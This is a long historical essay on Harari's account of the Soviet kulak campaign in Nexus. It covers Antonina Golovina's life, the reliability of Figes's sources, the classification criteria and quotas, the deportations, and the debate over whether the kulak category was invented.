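# Harari's Kulak Story in Nexus: Invented Categories in Soviet Bureaucracy and in AI

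## What does Harari say about the kulaks and Antonina Golovina?

*Nexus* (2024), by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, is a history of information networks from the Stone Age to artificial intelligence. Chapter 5 includes a short account of the Soviet campaign against the kulaks. *Kulak*, Russian for "fist", was a hostile name for a rich or exploiting peasant, and it became an official Soviet label for class enemies in the village. Harari argues that the Soviet state invented this class of enemies, and that the label had real effects because officials acted on it. He also treats the episode as a warning about twenty-first-century technology.

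One of Harari's witnesses is Antonina Golovina, whose family the authorities deported from its ancestral village as kulaks and, in Harari's telling, sent to live in the town of Pestovo. Boys at her new school taunted her. A senior teacher once made the eleven-year-old stand up in front of the other children and shouted that "her sort" were "enemies of the people, wretched kulaks!" The teacher added that they had deserved to be deported and that she hoped they would be exterminated. Golovina later wrote that she felt in her gut that kulaks were different from everyone else, "that we were criminals". She called the incident the defining moment of her life, and Harari writes that she never got over it.

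The deportation was part of collectivization, the campaign to merge peasant farms into collective farms, which reached its height between 1929 and 1933. Families had to hand over their land, animals and tools, and Moscow would decide what they grew. Many slaughtered their cows and horses first. By Harari's figures, 4 percent of peasant households belonged to collective farms in June 1929 and 57 percent by March 1930. Planners expected 98 million tons of grain in 1931. The official figure was 69 million, and the actual harvest may have been as low as 57 million. The leadership blamed sabotage, chiefly by the kulaks.

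### A label that works without being true

Harari's argument relies on a distinction between three kinds of reality. Objective reality, such as an asteroid, exists whether or not anybody knows about it. Subjective reality, such as the pain of a toothache, exists in a single mind. Intersubjective reality exists because many people share a belief in it. Money is the usual example, because a banknote buys bread only while people expect others to accept it.

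Harari connects this to an unusual view of information, that its main effect is to link people into networks, whether or not it describes the world accurately. Chapter 2 gives the example of Cher Ami, a carrier pigeon famous for saving an American battalion from its own side's shells in the First World War. The historian Frank Blazich found in 2021 that headquarters had learned the battalion's position about twenty minutes before the bird arrived, and that nobody can prove the bird was Cher Ami. The story still brought veterans and patriots to the Smithsonian to see the preserved body. Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, explains his idea that a false story may even connect people better than the truth, because it can be simple when the truth is complicated and uncomfortable. The review quotes Harari's description of Nazism and Stalinism as "exceptionally powerful networks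 held together by exceptionally deluded ideas".

The kulak in chapter 5 is a story of this sort that officials wrote into their records. They began with criteria that looked like measurements. If most families in a village had one cow, the few with three counted as kulaks. So did a family that hired two workers at harvest when most families hired none.

Officials then inferred character from property. Marxist doctrine, as Harari describes it, held that material conditions determine a person's social and spiritual nature, so people who lived by capitalist exploitation had to be greedy, selfish and unreliable. Most of the harm came from this inference. An official who accepted the doctrine could treat a count of someone's cows as showing how the owner would behave. The same judgment applied to the owner's children, who had hired nobody but had grown up in the same conditions.

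Government agencies, party offices and the secret police then recorded who was a kulak in card catalogues (*kartoteki*), archives and internal passports. Harari says people could not get rid of the label after that, and their children inherited it. Communist youth groups, the Red Army, universities and prestigious employers turned kulak children away.

Harari concludes that the kulak label was "entirely bogus" but still a very important thing to know about a Soviet person. For example, a factory manager in 1935 might have thought the idea of a kulak was nonsense, but would still have been foolish to ignore the word in somebody's file, because the police and the local party cell would not ignore it.

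That manager's case shows that the shared belief behind an intersubjective reality can be quite thin, which the definition passes over. Golovina described the morning of the deportation in a passage printed in *The Whisperers* (2007), the historian Orlando Figes's study of private life under Stalin. The Dublin Review of Books quotes it in *Forbidden Memories* (2008). Neighbours she had grown up with watched the family walk to the cart with soldiers alongside, and nobody said goodbye. "They were afraid," she wrote. The neighbours had only to expect that the soldiers would punish sympathy; they need not have believed that the Golovins exploited anyone. The girl in the Pestovo classroom, however, did half believe it. Harari writes of a category "invented by human mythmakers and imposed by ubiquitous bureaucrats", and in the village its power seems to have come mostly from being imposed.

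### The parallel with the witch hunts

Harari compares the campaign against the kulaks to the European witch hunts, particularly to *The Hammer of the Witches*, the fifteenth-century manual for witch-hunters by the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer. He sees the same reasoning in both, though he doesn't suggest that any Soviet official had read the book. Kramer imagined that witches serving Satan conjured up hailstorms to destroy crops, and Stalin's officials imagined that kulaks serving global capitalism sabotaged the economy. In both cases, people blamed a real misfortune on a hidden worldwide conspiracy and went looking for its members.

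The conspiracy theory of witchcraft lasted into the 20th century. Astral Codex Ten's *I. To The Republic, For Witches Stand* quotes Montague Summers, who translated Kramer's manual into English in the 1920s and still held that the witches had been "a vast political movement". Within a few years, the Soviet leadership was making a very similar claim about kulaks.

The people condemned as kulaks were also similar to those accused of witchcraft. Some villages held meetings to vote on who their kulaks were, and according to Harari they often chose isolated farmers, widows and old people, the sort of neighbours most at risk of a witchcraft charge three centuries earlier. Harari also pairs Golovina with Hansel Pappenheimer, a ten-year-old whom the Bavarian authorities tried as a witch in 1600 along with the rest of his family. Both children were labelled because of their families, not because of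 anything they had done.

Harari also contrasts the speed of the witch hunts with that of the campaign against the kulaks. The witch-hunters took three centuries to kill some fifty thousand people. Stalin called for "the liquidation of the kulaks as a class" on December 27, 1929, and his officials thought they could deal with millions of people in two years. They had telegraphs, trains, telephones, radio and a large bureaucracy. Better information technology had done nothing to expose the delusion, and it let the state act on it much faster. The Bolsheviks had also got rid of what Harari calls self-correcting mechanisms, such as independent courts and a free press, through which an institution finds and repairs its own errors.

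Harari makes less of a second difference between kulaks and witches. Some peasants did own three cows or hire their neighbours, whereas nobody has ever raised a hailstorm by magic. The parallel works best if "kulak" was as empty a word as "witch", and historians of the Soviet village disagree about whether it was.

### Golovina's life

*Nexus* has only a few sentences on Antonina Golovina. The Iofe Center's *Znamenskaya Antonina Nikolaevna*, held in a St Petersburg archive under her married name, gives a fuller outline of her life. She was born on February 24, 1923, in Obukhovo, a village in the Vologda region of northern Russia. She was eight when the authorities dispossessed her family in May 1931 and deported it to Western Siberia, where she was exiled to a settlement called Shaltyr. According to the Dublin Review of Books, she went with her mother and two younger brothers and spent three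 years at a logging camp, where some of the exiles had to live in holes in the ground after two barracks were destroyed. In 1934 she came to Pestovo, in the Leningrad region.

Harari's summary is misleading on one point. He writes that the family was deported "and sent to live in the town of Pestovo", which merges two moves three years apart and makes the classroom incident sound like part of the exile. Golovina reached Pestovo after the exile. The true order supports Harari's argument better, because it shows that the kulak label still applied after the punishment was over. The teacher was shouting at a child who had already been deported and come back, in a town that the Dublin Review of Books describes as full of former kulaks and their families.

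The archive's date for the deportation fits Figes's account, in which Golovina was eight at the time. She was eight from February 1931 to February 1932. The date also fits the course of the campaign. *"Special" Settlements, 1930-1933* (2020), published on The Dmitriev Affair, a website about the case of the Gulag historian Yury Dmitriev, dates the Politburo's plan for a new wave of deportations to February 20, 1931, about three months before the Golovins lost their home. Figes gives the place of exile as the Altai and the archive gives it as Western Siberia, which is consistent because the Altai was then part of the larger West Siberian region.

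In 1941 Golovina finished school with honours. According to the Iofe Center, the First Medical Institute in Leningrad rejected her as a "daughter of a kulak". She was eighteen, and according to the Dublin Review of Books, she decided at that age to hide her background from the authorities. She taught in an elementary school, entered the Sverdlovsk Medical Institute in 1943, transferred to the Leningrad Pediatric Institute a year later and graduated in 1948. By 1955 she held the degree of Candidate of Medical Sciences, roughly a doctorate, and she made her career at the Institute of Physiology in Leningrad. She had joined the Komsomol, the communist youth organisation, and later joined the party, remaining a member until 1991. She married twice and lived with each husband for more than twenty years. Neither knew about her time in Siberia until the Gorbachev period, and her daughter learned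 of it some years after that.

Parts of Golovina's life don't fit Harari's general statements. He writes that youth groups and universities refused kulak children, and that nobody could get rid of the stigma. But the Komsomol accepted Golovina. One medical institute rejected her and another admitted her two years later, so either the files had gaps or someone in wartime Sverdlovsk didn't check carefully. The system excluded people less consistently than chapter 5 suggests. Still, she got through by keeping quiet about her background for more than forty years, at home as well as at work, so the label continued to shape her life.

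### How far to trust the story

Harari introduces the classroom scene with the words "In her 1997 memoirs", but he was relying on Figes's *The Whisperers*. Memorial, the Russian society that documented Soviet repression, published the memoirs in St Petersburg in a 124-page book. Harari's endnote to the passage, however, cites only pages 145–47 of *The Whisperers*. His English for the teacher's outburst also matches, almost word for word, the English that the Dublin Review of Books quotes from Figes, though his version lacks the "here" after "exterminated".

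That would hardly matter if *The Whisperers* had a better reputation among the people who helped to make it. Memorial's staff carried out the interviews for the book. When the Moscow publisher Corpus prepared a Russian edition, it asked Memorial to supply the original wording of the quotations, and the researchers found so many discrepancies that Corpus dropped the project in 2010. Stephen Cohen and Peter Reddaway (2012), in *Orlando Figes and Stalin's Victims*, published three examples:

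- Figes quoted Natalia Danilova as saying that her family "could only whisper in dissent". The words do not appear in the transcript of her interview.
- He gave a prisoner named Mikhail Stroikov two uncles in the secret police and had a friend of the family shot. Cohen and Reddaway found no evidence of any uncles, and the friend lived almost to ninety.
- He described Dina Ioelson-Grodzianskaia, who survived eight years in the Gulag, as a "trusty" with small privileges. The interviews contain nothing of the kind.

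The New York Review of Books reported Memorial's verdict that Figes had been "too free with his material". Figes replied that he had accidentally pasted the Danilova quotation from an annotated file, and that Stroikov's daughter had mentioned an "Uncle Boria" in the OGPU, the secret police of the time. He wrote that most of the other complaints were matters of translation or interpretation, or were due to mistakes in Memorial's own sources, leaving "a handful of genuine errors".

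Golovina is not one of the examples, but that is limited reassurance, because the checkers had looked at only a few chapters when they gave up, and Cohen and Reddaway quote the chief researcher as writing that "the entire text is like this". The Iofe Center's entry is more useful because it lists Memorial's membership cards and Golovina's own book as its sources, not Figes, and agrees with him about the deportation and the later move to Pestovo. I doubt the dates are wrong in both.

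The teacher's exact words are less certain, because they rest on Golovina's memory of a day more than sixty years earlier, in Figes's translation. In the London Review of Books in 2008, when Memorial's staff were still writing letters in Figes's defence, Lewis Siegelbaum showed that Figes had rendered one interview "somewhat misleadingly". He also urged the greatest caution with anything a witness says about events so far back. The Dublin Review of Books notes that a surprising number of the amateur memoirists of the 1990s "remembered" events that they had apparently read about in famous Gulag memoirs. A humiliation in a provincial classroom is an unlikely thing to borrow, and Harari's argument doesn't depend on the teacher's wording. The medical institute's refusal supports the same point about inherited status without relying on remembered dialogue.

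### Other kulak children

Golovina's childhood was common. *Memories of Displacement*, by Michael Kaznelson and Nick Baron, explains that a Politburo resolution of January 30, 1930, made the household the unit of removal. The order therefore determined a child's status, whatever officials thought about heredity or character. Nearly two million people, including family members, fell into the two categories marked for camps or exile. Kaznelson and Baron drew on interviews with ten people deported as children to Narym, in south-western Siberia, and on unpublished memoirs by others. They also quote Maria Belskaia, who was born two years after Golovina and whose father was arrested as a kulak: "We were despised, distrusted and kept out of all sorts of places." A family could be labelled kulak on slight grounds. A Macmillan history textbook describes a girl named Anna whose family received the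 label because her father had opened a small shop in the village, at a time when the government allowed it.

Interviews and memoirs can come only from survivors, and death rates among exiled children rose sharply. Kaznelson and Baron limit their conclusions to their own regional sources, and they warn against treating the survivors only as victims. One woman told them how she had worked as a young girl to get bread for herself and her relatives while many around them starved. Golovina was probably unusual in her professional success, but not in joining the Party, since children of kulaks often tried hard to prove their loyalty. The Dublin Review of Books notes that some of the keenest informers came from such families.

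Golovina's silence was also typical. Kaznelson and Baron argue that stigma and silence reinforced each other because people hid what had happened to them, so each family could think it was uniquely cursed and no community of survivors formed. In an extreme case, Golovina eventually discovered that both of her husbands also came from families of "enemies of the people".

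## How did the Soviet state decide who was a kulak?

Before 1928 no Soviet law defined a kulak, although officials already used the word to keep people from voting in village soviets. Galina Dobronozhenko (2014), in *"Kulak" as Object of Social Policy in 1928–1929*, traces the first legal definition to the agricultural tax statute of April 21, 1928, which let assessors tax exploiting farms individually instead of at the standard rates. The finance commissariats sent out a list of the signs of such a farm, together with a target of about 3 percent of households in each republic.

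### The tests

By August 1928 local assessors had classified 405,000 farms as kulak, 1.6 percent of all farms. Moscow then heard that they were counting ordinary working farms as exploiters and ordered a review, which cut the figure to about 220,000, or 0.89 percent. According to Dobronozhenko, no later review was meant to remove households from the list.

The best-known definition is the government decree of May 21, 1929. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Kulak*, an entry written in 1989, before the archives opened, summarises it. A kulak farm had an income of at least 300 rubles a person and 1,500 rubles a family, and it also met at least one of these tests:

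- The family used hired labour.
- It owned a motorised machine, such as a mill, a churn or a fruit dryer.
- It rented out equipment or buildings.
- It engaged in trade.
- It had income that did not come from work, as the clergy did.

Cows, which Harari uses as his example, were not on the list, although local authorities could later add their own tests. They soon had to add some, because few peasant families earned enough to qualify. The households that officials classified as kulak had an average income of about 1,200 rubles, or 190 rubles a person, which is below both limits in the decree.

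The hired-labour test also caught people who were hardly capitalists. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, the main employers in the villages of the 1920s were poor: single women who needed a man's help, households headed by the very young or the very old, and farmers without a horse. Villages could therefore cite the official test when they picked the widows and old people whom Harari mentions.

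Historians usually describe the 1929 tests as so vague that almost any sound farm could fail them. Dobronozhenko disagrees, and her figures are good evidence that the tests were clear enough when applied strictly, but identified fewer kulaks than Moscow wanted. The tax rules of early 1929 protected any farm with an income under 500 rubles, or with less than about 125 to 150 rubles from exploitation. Moscow wanted assessors to find 2 to 3 percent of households. Between May and July they found 1.1 to 1.7 percent in the main grain regions of Russia and 0.4 to 1.2 percent elsewhere.

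In September and October 1929, to meet Moscow's existing target, the Soviet finance commissariat secretly abolished the minimum income for classifying a household as kulak and told local committees to loosen or drop the other limits. A single sign of exploitation was now enough, however little money or hired labor was involved. The number of kulak households rose to 706,600, or 2.8 percent.

### From the grain crisis to "liquidation"

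The pressure to find kulaks came from a grain shortage. Lynne Viola (2000), in *The Role of the OGPU in Dekulakization, Mass Deportations, and Special Resettlement*, explains that the state was paying too little for grain in 1927–28. Some peasants held their grain back for a better price or fed it to livestock, which sold for more. That year's war scare turned an economic problem into a political one. Officials began to treat storing grain as "hoarding" and selling it privately as "speculation", and they resumed the forced requisitions of the civil war.

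By the summer of 1929, village councils had to divide the state's demands among their own households. If a household fell short, the council could fine it five times the value of what it owed. Many better-off families sold up, either to pay or to stop looking like kulaks, a practice contemporaries called "self-dekulakization". According to official statistics, kulak farms fell from 3.9 to 2.2 percent of all farms in Russia between 1927 and 1929, and from 3.8 to 1.4 percent in Ukraine.

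Stalin announced the liquidation of the kulaks as a class at a conference of Marxist agronomists on December 27, 1929. Viola notes his choice of tense when he said "we have passed" to the new policy. Some regions had already been expropriating and exiling kulaks since the summer. The speech gave local officials a slogan but no instructions, and many of them began carrying out the policy without waiting for any.

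A Politburo subcommission had proposed a milder policy that month. It estimated that there were five to six million kulaks and thought it hopeless to exile them all. Under its plan, most would work on the collective farms without civil rights and could become full members after three to five years of good conduct. A new commission under Vyacheslav Molotov dropped the plan in January.

### The decree of January 30, 1930

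The Politburo approved Molotov's plan as a secret resolution, which Neodemocracy's *On measures to eliminate kulak farms in areas of complete collectivization* (2020) gives in a rough English translation with the archive reference. It divided kulaks into three categories:

- **Category one** was the "counter-revolutionary" activists. The OGPU would send them to camps and could shoot the organisers of terrorist acts and uprisings.
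- **Category two** was the remaining activists, especially the richest kulaks. They would go into exile in remote areas, normally with their families.
- **Category three** was everyone else. They would lose most of their property and move to new plots outside the collective farms, within their own district.

The resolution gives no test for telling a kulak from any other peasant, but it does limit the three categories together to about 3 to 5 percent of farms in the main districts. The Politburo presented this limit as protection for the middle peasants. But the strict count of the previous summer had found fewer than 2 percent even in the grain regions, so a local official could stay within the limit and still have to label peasants as kulaks who wouldn't have counted under the earlier rules.

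The OGPU was to send 60,000 people to camps and 150,000 into exile between February and May. The Politburo set these regional targets, in which each exile stands for a household:

| Region | Camps | Exile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine | 15,000 | 30,000–35,000 |
| Siberia | 5,000–6,000 | 25,000 |
| North Caucasus and Dagestan | 6,000–8,000 | 20,000 |
| Central Black Earth | 3,000–5,000 | 10,000–15,000 |
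| Urals | 4,000–5,000 | 10,000–15,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 5,000–6,000 | 10,000–15,000 |
| Lower Volga | 4,000–6,000 | 10,000–12,000 |
| Middle Volga | 3,000–4,000 | 8,000–10,000 |
| Belorussia | 4,000–5,000 | 6,000–7,000 |

Families of Red Army soldiers were exempt, and officials were to take special care with families that had long-serving factory workers. A public decree followed on February 1. It gave local authorities emergency powers, up to and including complete confiscation and eviction, according to the Presidential Library's *The mass collectivization began in the USSR*.

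### How the numbers grew

Regional committees divided their targets among counties, which passed them on to districts and village soviets. District authorities were to draw up the exile lists from decisions made at meetings of collective farmers, labourers and poor peasants, and county authorities were to confirm the lists. In practice, the numbers tended to rise at each step down. Viola's *The Campaign to Eliminate the Kulak as a Class, Winter 1929–1930* (1986) describes "constant upward revisions" as plans went down the chain of command.

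Her later archival work has many examples. Officials in the Urals worked under the slogan "better to overcount kulaks than to undercount them". On January 21, one county in the Central Black Earth region resolved to exile at least 3,000 kulaks and another 4,000 families, shortly before the Politburo set a target of 10,000 to 15,000 households for the whole region. On February 5, the OGPU leadership ordered its regional chiefs to stop racing one another for "naked quantities of arrests".

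It had little effect. By October 1 the police had arrested 283,717 people as category-one kulaks, nearly five times the target. Even in the OGPU's records, only 124,889 of them (44 percent) were kulaks. The Dmitriev Affair lists the others as clergy, small businessmen, tsarist officials, former landowners and teachers. An early report from the North Caucasus covered 5,272 arrests, including 714 former traders, 315 clergy and six poor peasants. Genrikh Iagoda, the OGPU's deputy director, wrote furiously in the margin that his men should arrest people for what was in their case, not for their social background. Yet two weeks earlier the OGPU's own directive had put moneylenders, former landlords and active members of church councils in category one.

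Deportations, unlike arrests, fell short of plan at first. In early February the OGPU planned to transport 142,000 families, but within days Iagoda cut the first round to 60,000 because Siberia and Kazakhstan were unready or unwilling to take them. By the end of 1930 the police had exiled about 113,000 families, fewer than the Politburo wanted. Arrests probably ran so far ahead of plan because they needed little more than a prison place and a *troika*, a three-person panel that passed sentence without a court, while deportations needed trains and a region willing to take the families.

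### Filling the list in the village

Some villages identified kulaks by their property, while others voted or drew lots, and many officials used the list of kulaks to settle scores. The Nation's *The Ice Forge*, a review of books by Viola and Figes, describes victims who were peasants who had simply "rubbed Communist officials the wrong way". Dobronozhenko found that officials recorded criticism of a local functionary as "anti-Soviet" and a drunken fight between neighbours as "kulak terror". Refusing to join the collective farm could be enough to be labelled a kulak, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Liquidation of the Kulaks as a Class*.

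Neighbours could also gain from the confiscations. Under the Politburo's rules, confiscated animals and tools went to the collective farm as the contribution of its poorest members, and labourers who joined the farm and had no home could live in the confiscated houses. The gains were often small. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine reports that by March 10, 1930 the authorities in Ukraine had expropriated 61,897 households and taken 58,520 horses and oxen, on average less than one animal per household.

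Harari illustrates the quotas with the family of Dmitry Streletsky. The chairman of their village soviet had orders to name seventeen kulak families for deportation. He found nobody in the village rich enough to qualify, but named seventeen families anyway, including the Streletskys. He evidently had some idea of what a kulak was supposed to be and knew that his neighbours didn't fit. Unlike the finance officials who were in the same position in the summer of 1929, he couldn't change the rules, so he ignored them. The village would also have needed at least 340 households for seventeen families to fall within the Politburo's 5 percent.

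The story depends on Streletsky's memory of what the chairman had said. Memorial interviewed him for *The Whisperers*, whose quotations Memorial's researchers later found unreliable. But he seems to have resisted leading questions. The Nation's reviewer read the transcript and found that the interviewer repeatedly asked whether he had been afraid of punishment, until he answered, "Listen, I didn't feel any fear." The shortfall in the 1929 tax count is independent evidence that his chairman's problem was common.

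When officials ran out of rich peasants, they could call others *podkulachniki* ("sub-kulaks"), meaning kulaks' henchmen. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, the term covered anyone who sympathised with the victims or disagreed with the authorities, including poor peasants and members of collective farms. Officials now inferred class allegiance from behaviour rather than judging character by property, so a peasant could no longer clear himself by showing that he owned nothing. Officials later extended the word "kulak" to incompetent farm managers and bookkeepers, and eventually to people who lived on charity.

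A good revolutionary record did not protect people either. The Dmitriev Affair's *Shot, Imprisoned, Deported, Recaptured* includes Luka Ryabikov, who had fought as a Red partisan in the civil war. The authorities dekulakized him in 1931, and he died of exhaustion at the White Sea Canal two years later.

### Deportation and deaths

The exiles travelled in trains of forty-four wagons, each carrying forty people, one stove and three buckets. Some journeys lasted sixteen days. One train from the Lower Volga carried more than 190 people over the age of seventy. OGPU headquarters complained that it was hard to see eighty- and ninety-year-olds as a danger to the revolution.

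They were going to special settlements, remote police-run places of exile where they had to live and work. In early 1930 most of these did not exist yet. Viola describes how, in the North, the police sent people fit to work ahead to build them or to cut timber, while their families waited in barracks and churches with about one square metre per person. By the end of March, 5,293 exiles in Arkhangelsk had fallen ill and 200 had died, all but eleven of them children.

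Harari writes that the state expelled about five million people from their homes, exiled or imprisoned two million of them, and shot up to thirty thousand heads of household. His total is a little high. Kaznelson and Baron add almost two and a half million people in the third category to the nearly two million in the first two, using figures for 1930 to 1933 from the economic historians Stephen Wheatcroft and R. W. Davies, for a total of about four and a half million. Families who sold their property and fled before the state expelled them could account for the difference.

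The figure of two million is well supported. In an extract published by The Dmitriev Affair, the historian Nicolas Werth counts 1,804,000 people deported in 1930 and 1931, most of them in 1931. He also gives about 20,000 death sentences by OGPU *troikas* in 1930 alone, so thirty thousand for the whole campaign is plausible. "Heads of household" is more doubtful, because fewer than half of the people arrested as category-one kulaks in 1930 were farmers.

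Far more people died in exile than were executed. A census on January 1, 1932 counted 1,317,000 people in the settlements, nearly half a million fewer than the police had deported. Werth attributes half of the loss to death and half to escape, which would mean about 240,000 deaths in two years, but this is only approximate because the OGPU also let some children go home. Another 151,000 settlers died in 1933, mostly of hunger. Together these come to about 390,000 deaths, not counting deaths in 1932, in the camps, by execution, or from famine in the villages the exiles had left.

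### Could anyone lose the label?

The state removed the kulak label from some people within months, although Harari says that people could not get rid of it. On March 2, 1930 Stalin published "Dizzy with Success", in which he blamed local officials for the excesses of collectivization, and commissions began to review cases. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine estimates that they rehabilitated about 10 percent of the deportees and let them go home. The OGPU also allowed young children to return to relatives if their parents agreed, and 35,400 had left the North by December. But the deportations resumed that autumn.

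Many more people left without permission. Viola's figures for 1932 to 1935 add up to about 554,000 escapes and 171,000 recaptures, though some people will have escaped more than once. Exiles in Vologda bought forged papers, and officials in one Urals county issued work books that described exiles as seasonal workers. Harari is right that the state kept extensive files, but a file could do little harm to someone nobody connected with it. Golovina later relied on this weakness when she hid her origins.

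The exiles got the vote back under the 1936 Constitution, but most could not go home until after the Second World War, and their restored rights gave them very little protection. On July 30, 1937, Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, signed Order 00447 against "former kulaks, criminals and other anti-Soviet elements". The order again set targets for each region, this time one for executions and one for people sent to camps. Figes counts 669,929 arrests and 376,202 executions in this operation, more than ten times the number shot during dekulakization.

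In 1937 the police treated being a former kulak as an offence in itself. The Dmitriev Affair records that Sergei Anisiferov, a peasant listed as illiterate, went into hiding in 1930 to avoid dekulakization. The police caught him and sent him to a special settlement, but he escaped, and they shot him in 1937. The brothers Andrei and Daniil Ovchinnikov had stayed in the settlement where the state put them in 1931. The police arrested both in 1937, shot Daniil and gave Andrei ten years in the camps, where he died in January 1938.

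Harari's claim therefore overstates what happened to the people, many of whom escaped or outlived the label, but it is roughly right about the records, which the police could reuse whenever they had a new target to meet. Streletsky wanted to join the Communist Party throughout his exile. It rejected him in 1952 but accepted him after 1956, and he later became party secretary at his factory.

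## Did the Soviet state invent the kulak?

Harari writes in chapter 5 of *Nexus* that the Soviets created "an entire nonexistent category of enemies". This is false if it means that the word "kulak" was new. It is partly true if it means that no real differences between peasants lay behind the word, or that officials ignored their own criteria. It is true if it means that the people labelled kulaks had no common identity and no plot.

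### The word before 1929

Russian peasants used *kulak* as an insult long before the Bolsheviks did. *The ‘peasant problem’ in the Russian revolution(s), 1905-1929* (Bernstein, 2017) cites the sociologist Teodor Shanin's view that villagers used the word for neighbours who lent money at interest or lived by trading, not for farmers who simply did well, even if they hired workers.

Peasants had plenty of debt to resent. After the abolition of serfdom in 1861, most had too little land and paid too much for it. In 1899 Ivan Koshko, who later governed Penza province, estimated that as many as half of Russia's 90 million peasants depended on loans from kulaks, who collected about 500 million rubles a year from them. Koshko was arguing for public credit at the time, so he had a reason to estimate high.

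Lenin published *The Development of Capitalism in Russia* the same year. He argued that the market was splitting the peasantry into a rural bourgeoisie and a class of labourers, with a shrinking middle. His rich peasant was an employer who produced for the market, somewhat different from the man the villagers were complaining about. Bernstein mentions Sergei Semenov, an improving farmer who feuded for years with a rich and conservative patriarch of his village and was murdered in 1922. Figes, who tells the story, thinks neither man was a kulak in Lenin's sense, but Bernstein thinks Semenov came close.

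In 1918, when the cities were short of food, Lenin proposed to count as a rich peasant anyone whose grain stocks, including the new harvest, were at least twice what the household needed for food, fodder and seed. That August he wrote that about two million of Russia's fifteen million peasant families were kulaks, rich peasants or grain profiteers. He called them bloodsuckers and vampires, and he ordered the Bolsheviks in Penza to publicly hang at least a hundred "known kulaks". Kulaks were therefore official enemies eleven years before Stalin announced their liquidation as a class.

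The state then changed its policy for several years. Under the New Economic Policy, which began in 1921 and restored a limited market, peasants could legally hire workers and, within limits, lease land, as Bruisch explains in *Knowledge and Power in the Making of the Soviet Village*. In March 1925 *Pravda* wrote that the task was no longer to stop well-off peasants from getting richer. By 1929, employing a labourer could mark a peasant as a class enemy.

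### Were the villages dividing into classes?

Soviet scholars argued about this openly until the end of the 1920s. The Agrarian Marxists, led by the economist Lev Kritsman, held that the return of the market was speeding up the division of the peasantry into classes. Their best-known opponent was Alexander Chayanov, an economist who advised the agriculture commissariat.

Chayanov thought that a peasant family worked to balance its consumption against the labour of its members, rather than to maximise profit. A young couple with small children has few workers for the number of people it must feed. As the children grow up, the family can farm more land and keep more animals, and when the sons marry and take their shares, the farm shrinks. A survey taken on a single day would therefore show large and small farms in a village even if every family passed through the same stages.

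Shanin later modified this theory, using data from 1910 to 1925. He found that households moved up and down for several reasons, and that the pressures levelling them outweighed those driving them apart. If he is right, many of the "rich" peasants in any one count would not have stayed rich. Other scholars have criticised his analysis and his data. Bernstein still finds Lenin's theory useful, but agrees that Lenin exaggerated the division and was wrong to infer a trend from surveys of a single moment. Lenin also expected economic differences to produce a class struggle inside the village, but such differences do not necessarily produce one.

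Kritsman responded by measuring relations between households instead of the size of their farms. These relations could be misleading on paper. The historian Moshe Lewin explains in *Bönderna och sovjetmakten* (1966), the Swedish edition of his *Russian Peasants and Soviet Power*, that a poor peasant without a horse often paid a richer neighbour to plough his strip with the neighbour's own horse and tools. The records then showed the poor man as the employer and the rich man as his hired hand. In 1928 Kritsman proposed a scheme that also took account of rented tools and land, and expressed as percentages how far each farm was exploiting, exploited or independent. Some of his listeners thought this was hair-splitting, and Kritsman admitted that the available statistics were too ambiguous for such fine distinctions.

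Other researchers produced figures anyway. Lewin collected these among others:

| Estimate | Period | Name for the top group | Share of households |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government tax commission | 1926–27 | Kulaks | 7.9% |
| Stanislav Strumilin | 1926–27 | Well-off | 3% |
| Strumilin, after a correction | 1927–28 | Well-off | 4.8% |
| Agricultural Institute | Published 1928 | Small capitalists | 3.6% |
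| Averbukh and Bryukhanov | 1928–29 | Kulaks | 4.5% |

Averbukh and Bryukhanov put another 14 to 15 percent of households in a separate "well-off" group. The researcher Gaister got much higher figures by adding a category of "entrepreneurs", which brought the top two groups to almost a quarter of households in the Urals. The Left Opposition, the party faction around Trotsky, used his results against the leadership, and Gaister had to retreat in a second article. Lewin concludes that nobody ever made a valid survey. Around 1929 the political authorities settled on 5 percent, which no research had confirmed.

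The village was still unequal. Lewin counts 2.76 million agricultural labourers in 1927, who worked twelve or thirteen hours a day in summer and earned at most half as much as state farm workers. But 63 percent of labourers had their own farms, and nearly a third of all households in Russia's wheat regions hired somebody. Only about half of the kulaks hired anyone. Kritsman reckoned that just 1 percent of households employed more than one labourer, so the employers were hardly a separate class.

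Even the richest peasants were not very rich. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, the income threshold in the 1929 decree was only about what an average industrial worker earned, and few of these peasants reached it. Robert Conquest, one of the first Western historians of the famine, called the classification of peasants "almost totally imaginary". The evidence for a distinct and stable class of capitalist farmers is weak, but Conquest's description goes too far if it means there was no exploitation.

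The scholars never settled the question. Chayanov lost his research institute in 1928, was in prison by 1930, and was shot in 1937. The Agrarian Marxists were still reviewing their studies at a conference in December 1929 when Stalin came on the last day and gave his speech on liquidating the kulaks.

### Who decided?

Officials applied written criteria until the strict count of 1929 found too few kulaks. The criteria therefore mattered at first, but from the autumn of that year they did little to restrain anyone.

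Lewin notes that party leaders liked the word *verkhushka*, the "upper layer", which sometimes meant only the kulaks and sometimes included the well-off. As the conflict grew, speakers and newspapers increasingly chose the vaguest terms. By 1933 Stalin was counting the kulaks and the well-off together as 15 percent of the old village, three times the figure that the authorities had accepted for kulaks alone.

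The tests also changed the behaviour they were supposed to measure. Peasants hired fewer long-term workers and more day labourers, partly because employers risked being classified as kulaks. Day labourers rose from 20 percent of agricultural labourers in 1927 to 39 percent in 1929.

Lewin returned to the problem in "Who Was the Soviet Kulak?", an essay reprinted in *The Making of the Soviet System* (1985). He answered, roughly, that a kulak was anyone the authorities called one. In "Ascribing Class" (1993), Sheila Fitzpatrick, a historian of Soviet society, compared Soviet classes in general to the legal estates of tsarist Russia, such as nobles, clergy and peasants. She argued that the state assigned people to a class, recorded it and attached rights and penalties to it.

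The two arguments are compatible, but Fitzpatrick's explains more about Antonina Golovina, who could inherit the status of kulak even though, at eight years old, she could not meet any economic definition of one.

### A common enemy without a common plot

Harari's phrase is about enemies, and on that point he is well supported. Fitzpatrick comes close to his view in *Everyday Stalinism* (1999), where she writes that the regime was "adept at creating its own enemies, whom it then suspected of conspiracy". It declared whole social groups hostile on the theory that they must resent what they had lost and would probably plot to get it back. Officials could therefore act against these groups without first finding a conspiracy.

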